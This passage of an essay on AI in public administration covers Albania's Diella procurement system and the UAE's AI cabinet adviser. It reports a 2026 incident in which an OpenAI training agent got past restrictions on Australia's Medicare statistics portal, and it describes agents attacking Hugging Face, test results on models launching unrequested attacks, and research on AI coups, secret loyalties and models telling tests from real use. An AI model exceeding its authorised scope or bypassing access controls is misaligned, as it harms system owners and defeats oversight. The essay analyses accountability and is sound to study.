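Using a program that can't be bribed should reduce corruption most where firms mainly bribe the officials who score bids, because the program would take over the scoring. A procurement expert whom Brojka interviewed thought AI could limit outside influence on evaluations, partly by replacing vague ratings such as "sufficient" with numbers.

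But someone has to choose the numbers. Suppose two firms bid for a contract. Firm A asks for €900,000 and has little experience, while Firm B asks for €1 million and has done many similar jobs. A program scores each bid out of 100 on price and on experience, then takes a weighted average.

| | Price score | Experience score | Total if price counts for 90% | Total if price counts for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
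| Firm A | 100 | 30 | **93** | 86 |
| Firm B | 90 | 100 | 91 | **92** |

The program does the arithmetic correctly and treats both firms alike. Firm B can still win by bribing the official who sets the weights to give price 80 per cent instead of 90. The official can defend the change by saying, truthfully, that experience matters. This bribe would be harder to prove than one to an evaluator who gave Firm A an absurdly low mark.

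A system that learns from past contracts would give a corrupt official other opportunities. If a ministry has spent ten years buying from a firm that paid bribes, a model trained on those contracts may learn to favor similar firms. Brojka warns that such a system would repeat the corruption while making it look legitimate. She recommends excluding tenders from the training data if they have been flagged for corruption. That would help, but frauds that nobody noticed would stay in the data.

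Officials also have to buy the system through a tender, which they must run without the system's help. The supplier then knows how the scoring works and may be the only one who can repair it. If one of the supplier's employees sells a bidder advance information about what the system scores highly, the evaluators may never find out.

Supporters of automation can fairly reply that the few choices left to people can leave a record. If an agency publishes the weights before firms submit their bids and cannot change them afterwards, Firm A can at least object to the 80 per cent weight in time. Losing firms could also recalculate the result themselves. A computer makes this checking easier, but publication and the right to complain are what expose a corrupt choice.

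AI can also help people outside the agency. Brojka mentions an early-warning system for suspicious tenders that Spanish citizens and academics developed, and a tool called Alice that Brazil's federal controller uses to look for fraud. Such a system can produce false alarms, but a corrupt procurement office can't simply shut it down. Brojka infers that Albania's amendments are meant to make officials' work easier rather than to let the public examine it. That seems the wrong priority for a government that says its problem is corrupt officials.

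I think the argument that machines can't be corrupted is right about evaluators but doesn't justify Diella. It would justify a published scoring formula that prosecutors, auditors and losing firms could test. It gives no reason to call the formula a minister, and little reason to leave it with an agency whose leaders are under investigation for rigging tenders. Erjon Curraj, an expert interviewed for the OCCRP investigation, pointed out that somebody has to control the data and guarantee that it is sound.

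### An adviser to the Emirati cabinet

In February 2026 Diella won an award for forward-looking government innovation at the World Governments Summit in Dubai, chosen from more than 1,500 entries. The host country was due to have its own AI system in cabinet by then. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, had announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. He said it would analyse decisions as they were being discussed and give technical advice.

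The system supports decisions rather than making them, so the question of whether software can hold office does not arise. It could help a cabinet by reading every briefing paper and pointing out, for example, that two ministries have given different figures for the same programme. But the announcement only describes the system's role. It is not evidence of what the system has advised since January 2026 or whether ministers listened. Cabinets nearly everywhere meet in private. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know what ministers asked it, how often they departed from its advice and how those decisions turned out.

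Emirati citizens have few ways to insist on that information. The rulers of the seven emirates appoint half of the 40 members of the Federal National Council, and voters selected by the rulers elect the other half. The council can discuss bills and question ministers, but it cannot block a law or dismiss the government.

Ministers in the UAE are still accountable in Bovens's sense, but to the rulers rather than to voters. An AI adviser might strengthen that kind of accountability, because a ruler who can see the system's analysis of a minister's proposal no longer has to rely on the minister's account of it. Soviet ministers feared roughly this from Glushkov's network. But this does not help a citizen harmed by the policy, who cannot see the analysis or vote against the minister.

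The common objection that AI takes power away from elected representatives has less force in the Emirates, where voters did not choose the cabinet. The danger there is that bad advice could go uncorrected for longer than in a country with a free press and regular elections. Even in Australia, which has both, Robodebt lasted for years.

Albania's experience also suggests that an elected parliament is not enough to ensure scrutiny. The majority approved Rama's government within hours of the uproar, after a 25-minute debate on its programme. Most of the useful scrutiny came from the 39 opposition members who went to court, prosecutors investigating AKSHI for other reasons, and journalists who kept asking what Diella actually did. Elections still helped, because they put those opposition members in parliament and gave them a reason to embarrass the prime minister.

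The Emirati government depends more on results for public acceptance because it isn't chosen by popular vote. This gives it a good reason to want sound advice from the system, but also a reason to keep quiet about bad advice.

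## AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

An AI agent takes actions itself, whereas Diella and the Emirati cabinet's adviser produce text that an official has to act on. Given a task, an agent can search websites, run programs and keep trying further steps until it finishes. Anyone who delegates work to an agent therefore assumes it will stay within its instructions, as a minister assumes a civil servant will.

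In June 2026 an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a research exercise that OpenAI had set. No government had asked it to do anything, and nobody's benefits or treatment depended on its answer. But a public agency that gave an agent real work would be relying on similar technology to stay within limits.

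### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains its models to find and analyse public information by giving them questions like those users might ask. One question was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to the company's statement, the model was supposed to answer from published statistics. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays much of that statement.

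The agent had trouble finding the figures. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament. It then got past the restrictions on Services Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Australian officials said the portal holds only aggregate figures and is separate from the systems for individual claims, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

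A human research assistant with the same question would know, without being told, that she may not break into the department's filing room. The agent kept pursuing its goal after reaching the limit of what it was allowed to do. It was an experimental model for internal use and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. We therefore can't infer from this case how often a public product would do the same.

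### Twelve weeks to reach a government inbox

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs. It had started the review because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal (18 June in some reports) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
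| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has learned of it, nine days after the email |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public |

Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the date in the documents. Either way, the company knew for about a month before telling anyone in Australia. It then wrote to Services Australia's address for security tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about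 a week before the government received formal notice, so the company had a more direct route.

OpenAI later explained that it had wanted to understand the facts first, but its email of 10 September was still inaccurate. The company wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but in the statement accompanying its public apology on 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved.

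The government's own systems did not detect the intrusion. Albanese said investigators would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Its chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company's response had not been good enough. He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

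Committee members asked why OpenAI had not contacted ministers immediately. Kwon said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for their technical counterparts, which in retrospect was a mistake, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. Kwon said this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours.

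In Bovens's terms, a forum had questioned and judged an actor but could impose few consequences on him. Parliament can bring down a minister, but it had not appointed Kwon and could not dismiss him. Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. An Australian committee has no practical way to compel someone who lives in California to attend.

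The committee also could not verify much of the evidence. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, said his company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. That may well be true, but the committee could not search the transcripts itself.

### Who could be charged?

Nobody has established whether the breach was a crime. According to the Associated Press report *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, published by Boston 25 News, it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law, while HeadTopics says it broke none. The federal police told parliament that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime.

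Prosecution is difficult partly because Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data applies only to a person who intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. OpenAI says it did not intend the access, and a prosecutor can't charge the agent. Tony Burke, the minister responsible for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

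On 10 November the Australian government published 18 recommendations from a rapid review by its own agencies and accepted them all. It also announced a new regulator that could penalise AI companies for breaching safety obligations, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. One recommendation was to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the offence would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company has not taken reasonable steps to prevent it.

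Such an offence would remove the need to find someone who intended the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. The proposal also resembles Finland's solution, because it moves liability from the harmful act to the earlier work of building and testing the system, though a company would be liable instead of a named official. It would be difficult to decide what counts as reasonable when an agent does something that nobody has seen an agent do before.

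Heavy penalties could also discourage companies from reporting their own breaches, the same concern Hirvonen had about Finnish officials. The government apparently sees this risk, since it is expected to give some protection to companies that report promptly.

Much of this is still a plan. In September, a minister hoped to introduce a bill by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that the third recommendation asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting. The government has made public what it intends to demand of AI companies, but it has kept the full review secret, including the findings about its own failure to notice. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Australians learned who knew what, and when, on 23 November, after Senator Fatima Payman asked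 for the documents.

### Better at the task, and further outside it

Many objections to automated decisions assume that the machine is not good enough. As a general claim, this is getting harder to defend:

- METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and later updates, the figure rises from under 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its estimates unreliable beyond that point.
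- ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about half a per cent in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent on the comparable version of the test, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Neither measure involves benefit claims, and completing only half its work correctly would be unacceptable for a tax office. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A government may still have good evidence that a particular system is too inaccurate for a particular job, but it should expect that evidence to go out of date quickly.

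A competent system can still exceed its authority, and greater ability can make this more likely. A weaker program given the question about skin medicines would have failed to get into the portal and reported that it could not find the figures.

In September OpenAI shelved the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The UK government's AI Security Institute measured how often models in a simulation carried out unrequested attacks on targets outside their task. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, The Next Web reported.

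The institute ran these tests with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off, so a customer's agent should do this less often. The figures also include only completed attacks, so part of the increase may come from greater skill, since the older model may have started attacks it failed to finish. But it makes little difference to the target whether a newer agent tries to exceed its instructions more often or just succeeds more often when it tries.

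### Officials who can say no

Perfect obedience would not solve everything either, because the instructions themselves may be unlawful. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought. It goes roughly like this:

1. A leader who wants to take or keep power illegally needs many people to carry out orders.
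2. Some of them may refuse, stall or tell a newspaper, and the leader can't be sure which ones.
3. The risk of this deters some leaders from giving the order at all.
4. Sufficiently advanced AI systems that are loyal to the leader could do the work instead.
5. The leader then needs hardly anyone's cooperation, and the deterrent disappears.

Davidson and his colleagues worry mainly about coups and about systems much more capable than today's. They also discuss developers who build secret loyalties into a system and small groups that keep the most powerful systems to themselves. But their argument about refusal also applies to ordinary offices.

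In September 1972 President Richard Nixon's lawyer, John Dean, gave the head of the US tax authority, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 200 political opponents to investigate. Walters took it to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Walters then locked the list in a safe. A program for selecting audits would have accepted the names unless someone had designed it to reject them.

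A government that automates such an office loses this protection even if the system never makes a mistake. The loss would not show up in accuracy measures, and voters might not notice it until someone sent the next list.

### Building the refusal into the machine

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse orders to break the law. They argue that in government and other high-stakes settings, an agent should be loyal to the person it works for only within the law. It should comply rigorously with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whatever that person tells it to do. They call an agent without this restraint an "AI henchman".

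O'Keefe and his colleagues think language models can read a statute and reason about how it applies to a situation its drafters did not foresee. In their view, programmers therefore no longer need to translate each legal rule into code, which is the approach lawyers used to imagine and Finland's tax authority uses. They would place legal duties directly on AI agents. This need not give the agents rights or make them legal persons, and the people who build and use them could also remain liable.

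The proposal covers both kinds of failure. An agent that obeyed the law would refuse to act on Nixon's list, and it would not enter a closed government portal on its own initiative.

Getting an agent to follow a rule is harder than writing the rule. OpenAI already intended its model to use only published statistics, but the model didn't do so. The tests of the Astra models suggest that developers have not solved this problem, and a government would not solve it by writing "must obey the law" into a contract.

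The law is often unclear, and courts exist partly to settle what it means. Agents that refused every doubtful instruction would in effect take over that job, and they could all refuse to carry out a minister's lawful but unusual policy. But much unlawful conduct would get through if they refused only obvious crimes.

German federal civil servants who doubt that an order is lawful must raise the matter with a superior and, if the superior insists, with the next one up. If that person confirms the order, the official must carry it out and is no longer personally responsible for it, unless the order is recognisably criminal or violates human dignity. An AI agent could follow the same steps. Its objection would then be on file for a court or parliamentary committee to find, and anyone who overruled it would have had to do so under their own name.

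An official can also refuse to do something lawful because it is wrong, and sometimes we are glad when they do. A government with a loyal majority can legalise what it wants to do, and a law-following agent would then help do it. O'Keefe and his colleagues could answer that it should, because nobody elected the agent. An agent that overruled parliament on moral grounds would have the unaccountable power that people fear from machines.

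### How often do officials refuse?

The case for human officials is weaker if they seldom refuse orders. Most of the senior officials who knew about the legal problem with Robodebt went along with the scheme. Walters had the backing of a cabinet minister, but a junior clerk who refuses an order risks her job, and the order may be given to someone else.

Officials also exceed their authority without being ordered to. In 2016 the Associated Press found that, over three years, American police officers and staff had been fired or suspended or had resigned in more than 325 cases after misusing confidential databases. Some had looked up former partners or neighbours. The OpenAI agent also accessed files it had no right to, but it had no such personal motive and, as far as anyone knows, accessed nobody's private records.

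A well-tested AI system might do better than this, because an agency can give a model 1,000 unlawful orders before using it and see how many it obeys, which it can't do with recruits. AI systems also leave better records. OpenAI could reconstruct what its agent had done two months earlier, which would be much harder with an official who had glanced at a file and remembered it. But searching these records is expensive. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day looking for other incidents.

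An agency would need about 300,000 independent tests without a single failure to be 95 per cent confident that a system oversteps its authority in fewer than one case in 100,000. In general, if a system oversteps in none of *n* such tests, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Even at one case in 100,000, an office that decides a million claims a year would average ten such cases annually. The tests must also resemble the real work, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use.

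In the available comparison, language models were far more likely than people to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues had participants instruct either a person or a language model to do tasks in which cheating paid. Explicitly prohibiting cheating on the specific task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The models are now old and the stakes were small, but developers would have to show that newer models behave differently.

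A model that refuses unlawful orders more often than any single official might still be a weaker check than a group of officials. Suppose an unlawful order needs 200 officials, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent. Now suppose 200 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. If all the copies respond alike, the chance that at least one refuses is still 95 per cent.

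Officials in one department often comply together because they share a boss and take cues from each other. Copies of a model can also act differently. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined in. If one person in 200 refuses, that achieves little unless they can stop the work or tell someone outside.

Davidson and his colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a fault or hidden loyalty in one developer's models doesn't affect every system. This would restore some of the variety of a large staff, but how much depends on how different the models are. Companies that train on similar data with similar methods may produce systems that obey the same bad orders.
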